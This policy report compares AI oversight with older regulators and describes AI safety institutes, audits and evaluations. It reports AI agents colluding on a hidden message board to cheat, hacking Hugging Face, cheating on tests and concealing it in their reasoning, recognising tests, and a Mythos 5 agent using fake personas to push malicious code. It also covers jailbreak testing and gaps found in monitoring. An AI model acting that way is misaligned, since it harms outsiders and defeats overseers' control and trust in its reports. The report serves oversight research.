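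In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crash killed 189 people. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in the same way, killing 157.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames the 737 MAX crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the committee's five main factors, including pressure to compete with a new Airbus model and "conflicted representation",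 in which Boeing employees were supposed to act for the FAA while working for Boeing. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, but the inspector general's separate inquiry also found serious weaknesses in how the FAA delegated its work.

The Boeing employees who did the checking had all the skill they needed and more information than any outside auditor could have collected, but the FAA had no reliable way to get that information from them. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had a clear warning of its own and still did not ground the plane, so delegation explains the first crash better than the second.

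Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee a manufacturer picks to act on the agency's behalf, and it assigns its own advisers to them. It may not delegate decisions about critical new design features until it has checked the safety assumptions itself. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and managers who pressure these employees can face penalties. But Boeing still pays the employees it picks. In February 2024 an expert panel set up by the same law reported that Boeing's reorganisation had made retaliation against them harder but not impossible.

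### METR's access to OpenAI

No law requires AI developers in the US to accept outside auditors, so evaluators depend on invitations. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. METR, a non-profit evaluation group, has had the deepest access so far. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

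A more demanding job followed after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, to study how the agents had behaved. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that their 91-page report came out on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report.

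OpenAI's agreement with the investigators covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration (Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators could not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in had spread or whether the planned remedies were adequate. Nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using such message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

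METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied the AI usage, worth about $400,000 at list prices, that the investigators needed to read some 1,300 transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading, and in at least one case the AI's analysis played down an agent's deception. Commenters on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation* argued that the report shouldn't be called independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse access next time. METR states that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This answers the concern about redactions in this report, but leaves open whether OpenAI would grant access for another investigation.

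METR also took part in a review of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents for misbehaviour. One METR employee and one from Redwood worked on it from 21 July to 11 August. According to Rein and Kaufman's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), the pair could see OpenAI's internal code, the monitor's settings and internal documents, and interviewed about a dozen staff. They found several gaps. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the gaps that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026). OpenAI also says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of its most capable models.

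The full 61-page report on the monitoring system went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff, and METR published a shorter account on 22 October. It makes sense not to publish ways to evade a monitor. But the public account described the system as it had been three months earlier, and nobody was required to give a government body the full version.

### Audit standards and licensed verifiers

Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, wants audits to become routine, and co-founded a think tank called AVERI to work out how. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and 47 co-authors propose that auditors get secure access to private information and examine the whole company, including its security,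 its safety decisions and the models it uses only internally.

The paper defines four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit deserves. The first resembles the limited outside testing that some developers already allow. The fourth would be strong enough for countries to rely on in a treaty, so it has to hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends the first level as a baseline for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A published scale would at least stop a company from presenting a two-day visit as a full audit. Until a law requires audits, AVERI hopes that business customers and insurers will demand them. Even then, a developer could still shop around for a lenient auditor, as Gujarat's plants did.

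Several US bills would give private verifiers a legal role. California's legislature has passed SB 813, under which the state would certify independent verifiers by 2028 (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). An early version of the bill made verification voluntary. As an incentive, a developer whose model had passed could use that as a defence if sued over harm the model caused. Verifiers could withdraw their approval, and the state could revoke a verifier's licence.

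Two federal bills would require audits. The Great American AI Act, which its sponsors released in June 2026, would require an audit of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. OpenAI supports the other bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls that bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late unless verification is truly independent and companies keep records as events happen.

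The table compares the main AI arrangements with Gujarat's reformed audits. The AVERI entries apply when no law requires the audit, and the SB 813 entries describe the bill's early version.

| Arrangement | Who selects the checker | Who pays | Who sees the report | What follows from a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat since 2015 | Software, at random | The plant, at a fixed fee | The plant and the pollution board | Anything from a warning letter to closure |
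| METR's August investigation | OpenAI | METR, with AI credits from OpenAI | The public, after possible redactions | Nothing automatic |
| METR's review of monitoring | OpenAI and METR, by agreement | METR takes no payment for assessments, as a standard policy | OpenAI in full, the public in summary | OpenAI decides what to fix |
| Audits to AVERI's standards | The developer | Probably the developer | The developer and whoever demanded the audit | Lost customers or costlier insurance |
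| SB 813 | The developer, from a licensed list | Probably the developer | The verifier and the developer, with yearly reports to the state | Loss of the legal defence |

In every AI arrangement in the table, the developer at least helps choose its checker. A licence sets a minimum standard for checkers, but Gujarat's licensed auditors still falsified more than a quarter of their readings.

### Would private evaluators be quicker?

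The main argument for private evaluators is speed. METR and Redwood published their findings about six weeks after the period they studied, while the SEC and CFTC took nearly five months to explain the flash crash and the House committee spent 18 months investigating the 737 MAX. Private groups can also hire without civil service rules, and developers may show more to evaluators who cannot fine them. The cost of the August investigation also supports using private evaluators, since its AI use alone would have consumed 4% of the annual budget of the US government's AI testing centre.

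But the investigators were quick partly because OpenAI let them in and because the agreement excluded the questions that would take longest to answer, such as whether the safeguards worked. A government team with the same access and narrow task might have finished just as fast. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) adds that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Under the legal defence in the early version of SB 813, for example, developers could easily protect themselves from lawsuits if they were able to choose a lenient verifier.

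Private evaluators could keep most of their speed if a public body chose them, set their fees and received their full reports. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a similar arrangement, in which a clearinghouse would accredit and fund evaluators. Funding need not be a serious obstacle, since a levy of 0.1% on OpenAI's 2025 research and development spending would have raised about $19 million.

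Gujarat's other changes would be harder to copy. Random assignment worked there because dozens of audit firms could do the same fairly simple job, whereas only a few groups can now investigate a frontier developer. An evaluator also needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complicated clients, but that would also give the auditor more time to get friendly with the firm.

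Auditors can repeat a check only if the evidence is still available. After the July attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model behind most of it, so METR could not run tests on that model, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. The company may have had good security reasons. But a second evaluator could not have checked the first one's conclusions by retesting the model, as the engineering colleges did with Gujarat's waste water. A law requiring audits would also have to require developers to preserve the models and records involved in a serious incident, under tight security, until the auditors had finished.

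## What staff, money, access and powers do AI safety institutes have?

Governments have also set up their own testers, known as AI safety institutes. Most can test advanced models and advise on the risks, but cannot demand access or block a release. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a 2023 meeting where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that the pace of AI surprised even them. The US Commerce Department created its own institute in November 2023. It has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Unlike both, the EU's AI Office also enforces a law, the AI Act.

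| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff (2026) | Less than a third of AISI's (July 2026) | More than 125, across all AI policy (2025) |
| Budget | £66 million a year (2026) | $10 million a year, or about $15 million with a loan (2026) | €46.5 million to set it up (2024) |
| Compute | Priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion (2026) | An allocation promised by Anthropic (June 2026) | No separate figure (2026) |
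| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary, and Anthropic withheld one (September 2026) | Voluntary agreements with at least five developers (May 2026) | Mostly voluntary until a model reaches the EU market (2026) |
| Legal powers over developers | None (May 2026) | None (July 2026) | Can demand documents and access, order recalls and impose fines (since August 2026) |
| Publication | Frequent reports, some findings private (October 2026) | Own reports stopped (June 2026) | Guidelines and a code of practice (July 2025) |

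### Budgets and staff

AISI's £66 million is worth about $88 million. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put that at almost six times CAISI's funding. Four months later, ABC News put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. Most of the difference between these estimates comes from a loan. Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, and a federal fund for modernising government technology has lent it another $10 million over two years, bringing its 2026 funding to about $15 million. AISI's funding is 5.9 times CAISI's with the loan and 8.8 times without it. The gap between 8.8 and ABC's figure of eight probably reflects rounding, an older budget or a different exchange rate.

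The Star compares $10 million with the £360 million of government money behind AISI, which would make the ratio almost 50. But the £360 million is presumably a total for several years, since it is more than five times AISI's current annual budget.

Both budgets are tiny compared with a developer's. Even AISI's would cover less than two days of OpenAI's research and development spending at its 2025 rate. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in early 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year.

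Spending on tests is a more useful comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's risks and tests, reports that the company used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an older Nvidia chip to search automatically for ways around the model's safeguards before its July 2026 release. Assuming an hour on that chip costs $1.50, the search cost about $1 million, or a tenth of CAISSI's yearly appropriation, for one kind of test on one family of models.

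AISI's compute is harder to value because the £1.5 billion figure is for a national programme. AISI has priority in that programme, but other researchers use the same machines.

Both institutes seem to have skilled staff. AISI's leaders have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and GCHQ, the UK's communications intelligence agency. Transformer reports that people in Washington consider CAISI's technical staff among the best there, and CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. But AISI pays staff below senior leadership at most £145,000 a year, and many of its staff turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. Relying on people to accept much lower pay may make it hard for AISI to keep its staff or to grow.

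Other countries' institutes are smaller. Japan's had about 30 staff in late 2025, when the government promised to double that number quickly and eventually reach 200. Singapore's is based in a university research centre that the government set up with S$50 million in 2022. Neither can compel a developer to hand over a model. They can use AISI's free testing software and share work with larger institutes through an international network, which met in Seoul in July 2026 to compare testing methods.

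### How testing before release works

An institute usually begins working with a developer under a voluntary agreement. On 5 May 2026 CAISI, which is part of the standards institute NIST, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements allow testing in classified facilities, and experts from other agencies can take part.

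One question testers try to answer is what a model could do if its safeguards failed. This requires a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, so developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute also gives models access to the open internet and disables some safety filters. During such testing in July 2026, agents acted against real people and organisations.

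The testers also examine how hard it is to get past a model's safeguards. They look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting the model that defeat those safeguards. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which works on many forbidden requests without being redesigned. The Star's reporter watched an AISI team ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, the team used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them a recipe.

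AISI can often see more than an ordinary attacker, who sees only the chatbot's answers. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave AISI "grey box" access, meaning a partial view of how the safeguards work. AISI could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the reasoning of the AI monitor that decides whether to block an answer, and could see immediately how the filters had labelled each attempt. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), Anthropic said in 2025 that it had given government testers models at several stages of development, along with internal security information and data from its filters.

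This access covers a model's safeguards much better than its training. AISI's researchers do not learn how developers train the leading models, so they have to infer a model's tendencies from its behaviour, which may differ when the model recognises that it is being tested.

No rule sets how long testing lasts. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave four private testing firms access from 3 June and published the system card on 9 July, just over five weeks later. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

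A few weeks may be enough to find a weakness, since AISI often needs only hours. Testers are more likely to run out of time when checking the fix. Once they report a jailbreak, the developer tries to reproduce it, changes the safeguards and, if there is time, lets them attack again. The developer then decides whether to release the model and usually summarises the tests in its system card. AISI publishes some of its results and shares others only with companies and certain government agencies.

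Access can also end without explanation. The Financial Times first reported that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI, although comparable US organisations did get it. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, UK officials feared that American developers were turning protectionist. Anthropic had paused some outside cyber evaluations after AISI's July incident. That may partly explain why AISI did not get the model, but Anthropic has not said so.

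Miles Brundage, whose think tank promotes independent audits, called Anthropic's reported decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AISI a "worrying precedent". Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argued that any British strategy relying on AISI for more than two years was "unserious", because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. But one withheld model is weak evidence of a trend. A government spokesperson told ITPro that, at about the same time, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

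### What have the institutes' findings changed?

Government testers have found weaknesses in AI products that companies say they then fixed. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's researchers combined the flaws into an attack that could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Anthropic said the same year that a universal jailbreak found by government testers had led it to restructure its safeguards, which should also stop related attacks.

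In April 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The jailbreak took about six hours to develop. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final result because the version it received had a configuration problem.

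Three months later, AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, and it seemed to perform as well as it did without the jailbreak. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each attack AISI reported, then released the model. According to the system card, AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

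This record supports the case for small, skilled institutes. OpenAI's automated search used far more computing than most outsiders could afford, and OpenAI reduced the success rate of the best attack this search found from 10% to zero. AISI still found attacks that worked, often within hours. In the deterrence model, r, the share of problems that a check finds, seems fairly high for this kind of weakness. But F, the penalty, is close to zero, because AISI cannot fine a developer or delay a release. Developers fix what AISI finds because they want to, or because the findings would embarrass them.

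Safeguards have improved over AISI's lifetime. According to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025), AISI had tested more than 30 models by December 2025 and found jailbreaks in all of them, but jailbreaking them took its testers 40 times as long as it once had. AISI's reports probably contributed to this improvement, although the developers were also strengthening safeguards for their own reasons.

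Institutes can also use their findings to warn people outside the company. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the US with access. Six days later, AISI reported that the model was the first to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Security experts widely cited the result. Anthropic had decided to withhold the model from general release before AISI confirmed the danger, so the finding did not cause the restriction.

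Independent results can also complicate a company's own account of its model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the previous family. On 28 September AISI reported that in simulations Astra attempted unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings could be right, since a model can improve on most tests and get worse on one. Customers had been using Astra for more than three weeks before AISI published its result.

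CAISSI's record is harder to judge. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, CAISSI tested the model's biological and cyber capabilities. Transformer notes that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISSI with finding none. CAISSI may have found fewer, or it may have reported them through classified channels. It has not been free to publish its own account since June 2026.

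### CAISSI in 2026

In April the Commerce Department appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI, but the White House removed him after four days. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and the defence secretary had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Transformer attributes the removal partly to this hostility. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run CAISI as well.

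For a short time CAISI seemed to be gaining importance. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the May testing agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed without explanation the section of its website about the agreements.

The executive order of 2 June then gave the main new job to agencies other than CAISI. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. The head of the NSA decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that some officials thought the process duplicated CAISI's work.

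The administration also stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments. CAISSI's earlier reports had publicly compared Chinese and American models and described security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISSI publish where possible, arguing that its research helps companies and other testers. In July, however, AISI's website carried the two institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. AISI put out nearly 20 posts between June and October.

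On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to ban foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share one underlying model. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered foreign employees of US companies and security specialists in allied countries. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for all users.

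The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models, including a competitor's, could find the same flaws. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

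CAISSI had apparently tested the model days before the ban, and Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and other officials afterwards. Transformer concludes that this work had little influence on the decisions, which it attributes to a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. It reports that the Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access. CAISSI also played only a small part in the government's decisions to delay and then approve GPT-5.6.

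Anthropic says CAISSI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That may be true, but the public has to rely on Anthropic's account of what the researchers concluded.

The rules for later releases are just as hard to see. In November the White House's cyber office declined to give the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, key documents about the voluntary testing framework. The refusal came despite an agreement the two had reached in September after a freedom of information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

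### Does working closely with the White House help?

In November 2026, two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. They also worry that politics could influence decisions on cybersecurity and biological weapons, where the government needs accurate technical advice even when it is unwelcome.

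Others argue that closeness to the president could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June give this argument some support, because CAISSI had examined the model, but the people who decided what would happen to it worked elsewhere and could ignore the results. An institute with direct access to those people might at least be heard.

An institute can be close to government and still publish its findings, as AISI does. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and it works with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. But AISI publishes much of its work, so outsiders can compare its findings with what ministers say. CAISSI lost the freedom to publish about five months before the new reporting line came to light. If the White House changed or ignored a finding now, people outside the government would probably not know.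 The independence objection therefore seems stronger while CAISSI cannot publish.

Congress has not defined CAISSI's duties in law, so an administration can expand, bypass or close it largely as it likes. A bill before Congress would define those duties and modestly raise CAISSI's budget.

### What the EU AI Office can demand

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which formally holds the office's powers. The AI Act's criteria for classifying a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" include training that took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that frontier models exceed. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to notify the Commission, test the models for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

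On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can now:

- demand documents and information, including how the company trained and tested a model
- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code
- order a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model
- fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

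For a company with annual revenue of $13 billion, roughly OpenAI's in 2025, the maximum fine would be about $390 million. That is a significant sum, but only about 2% of what OpenAI spent on research and development that year. An order to withdraw a model from the EU would probably worry a developer more.

The European Commission can evaluate a model only if the documents it has obtained are insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act does not require developers to get approval before releasing a new model, but companies that signed the EU's code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised to send the AI Office a report on each new model's risks by the time they release it.

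So far the Commission seems to have relied on guidance, the code and discussions with companies. In the first four months of these powers, it does not appear to have announced a fine, a compulsory evaluation or a recall under them. It may have made requests in private, and four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case.

Other EU bodies still have to negotiate for access. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026 after months of talks, but had no access to Mythos 5.1 at that point. The AI Office might have had a stronger claim to access. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to selected US organisations, but it made Fable 5.1, which runs on the same underlying model, generally available. If Fable 5.1 was on sale in the EU, the Commission could probably have demanded access to it, but only after its release.

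## How does overseeing AI developers differ from the older cases?

Staff at the IRS or the SEC would recognize some of the problems AI safety institutes have, namely low pay, voluntary access and weak penalties. But the institutes also have problems that older overseers met rarely or in milder forms, and a few advantages that tax inspectors lack.

### Checking models with other models

AI overseers increasingly need the developers' own models, because AI agents produce more records than people can read. A tax inspector, by contrast, can read a return without the promoter's software. After finding that its Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did), according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A simple filter picked out 9.2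 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. One person spending ten minutes on each of the 9.2 million would need about 900 years.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how AISI uses a language model to look for cheating in its test records. In July 2026, AISI reported using frontier models to search its own research platform for security mistakes. Antivirus makers depended on Microsoft to see what was happening inside Windows, but they wrote their own scanners. An AI safety institute may depend on the same few companies for both access to the models it examines and the tools it uses to examine them.

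The checking model may share the faults of the model it checks. When AISI asked models about their own cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. A model that excuses a shortcut in its own work might also excuse it in another's, although AISI did not test that. The AI that helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack played down an agent's deception at least once. AISI compared its monitor's results with cheating that people had found by hand, and it treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

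AI searches can also miss things because they overlook some of the records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent and reported three break-ins. The agent had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, from January 2026. Anthropic found it in August, about seven months after it happened, while gathering records to share with METR. Since preparing for an outside check led to the discovery, the case is a modest argument for having such checks.

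The other danger is that a developer changes or retires the model an institute relies on, or refuses access to it. Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, partly protect against this because no provider can withdraw a copy the institute already holds. They are also cheaper. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model that got about as far. But open models trail the best closed models by several months, so an institute that relied on them would be checking new models with older ones. Using one company's model to check another's is probably better while access lasts, though it would not help if every company withdrew access at once.

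### Models at work before outsiders see them

A new car does little harm until the maker sells it, but an AI company can use a model for its own coding and research as soon as training produces something useful. In October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* warned that risks were emerging earlier, during development, and that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to oversee frontier systems.

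No public figure seems to exist for the typical delay between a model's first internal use and its first outside test, so the evidence comes from single cases. Before Anthropic let its staff use Mythos Preview more widely as an agent, it ran a new 24-hour review for signs of misalignment. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic acknowledged that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, while it was monitoring internal use. Long tasks on networked computers were hard to test in 24 hours. A longer review would have helped, but some of this behaviour might have appeared only in real work.

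The institute argues that control should rest less on tests before release and more on gradual rollout, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to continue. This approach would suit an overseer with permanent access to the company but would do little for one that sees the model for only a few weeks.

An early test can also go out of date before a new model replaces the one tested. AISI first tested a version of Mythos Preview that completed a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model succeeded in six of ten. With so few attempts, that rise could be luck, but the later version also completed a second simulated attack in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. An overseer that tests each named model only once could miss such a change.

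Governments can lengthen the delay too. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites a September 2026 Politico report that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 was weak evidence of a trend on its own, but the White House request covered several developers, which is better evidence that AISI's access depends on American politics as well as on the companies' goodwill.

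### Products that act during their own tests

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised an emissions test, but an AI model may recognise a test, or cheat in one, without anyone at the company intending it.

AISI counts it as cheating when a model takes a shortcut to the goal by leaving the scope of a task or breaking its rules. In its cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system. Some models searched the internet for the answer, and others probed the software that ran the test. All five models analysed, from OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

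Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. AISI found that they often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning, and that some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. So an overseer cannot rely on asking the model or reading its reasoning. AISI's staff check transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and they know of no successful cheating in the published results. These checks take time, and testers often have little of it before a release.

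Tests can also contain clues that they are tests. In April 2026 AISI described placing an open-source agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted software. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation running it, inferred the identity of a human operator and reconstructed part of AISI's research history. If a model behaves better when it detects a tester, its test results will overstate how well it behaves elsewhere.

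### AISI's July 2026 incident

In late July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated networks by having agents try to find a protected piece of data. It ran the task 122 times with seven models. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full capabilities. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The table combines AISI's figures with a count of Mythos 5's runs from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

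| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they were not independent. The share of runs is a better measure, and for Mythos 5 it was 21%.

In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented people to press a real maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, which later agents found and used. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided through human vigilance, with no technical barrier to prevent it.

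The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. They had no system for monitoring the test in real time, and such a system might have caught the agent days earlier.

AISI attributed the incident partly to a mistake in the instructions that led some agents to believe the task had no legitimate solution, but other agents misbehaved with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. It had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk with those models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

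AISI had already received a warning. During an earlier test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to complete, a model tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert. AISI published an account of this on 21 July, four days before the new incident began. It had strengthened its own systems in response, but the agents in its simulated networks could still access the open internet.

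AISI had plenty of skill and better access than most overseers, but it still fell behind because a decision that was reasonable for one generation of models stayed in force for the next. A rule that old risk decisions be reconsidered for every new model might have prevented this, while more expert staff might not have.

In AISI's favour, it found the problem within three days, published an account a week later and paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute then tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring and adopted a new approach to designing tests. It resumed most testing around 1 October. The repair took about two months, during which Anthropic and OpenAI both released new frontier models.

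Among the older overseers, antivirus researchers come closest to facing this problem, since they run live malware to see what it does. They assume the malware is hostile and isolate it first, whereas AISI had assumed that models with safety training would stay within their task.

AISI later reran the incident in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. The researchers therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model wrote that nothing was real.

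Good behaviour is harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models did better in these simulations. The models may have been better trained or may have recognised the test. If they recognised the test, the improvement is weak evidence of how they will behave in real work.

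### How fast the gap grows

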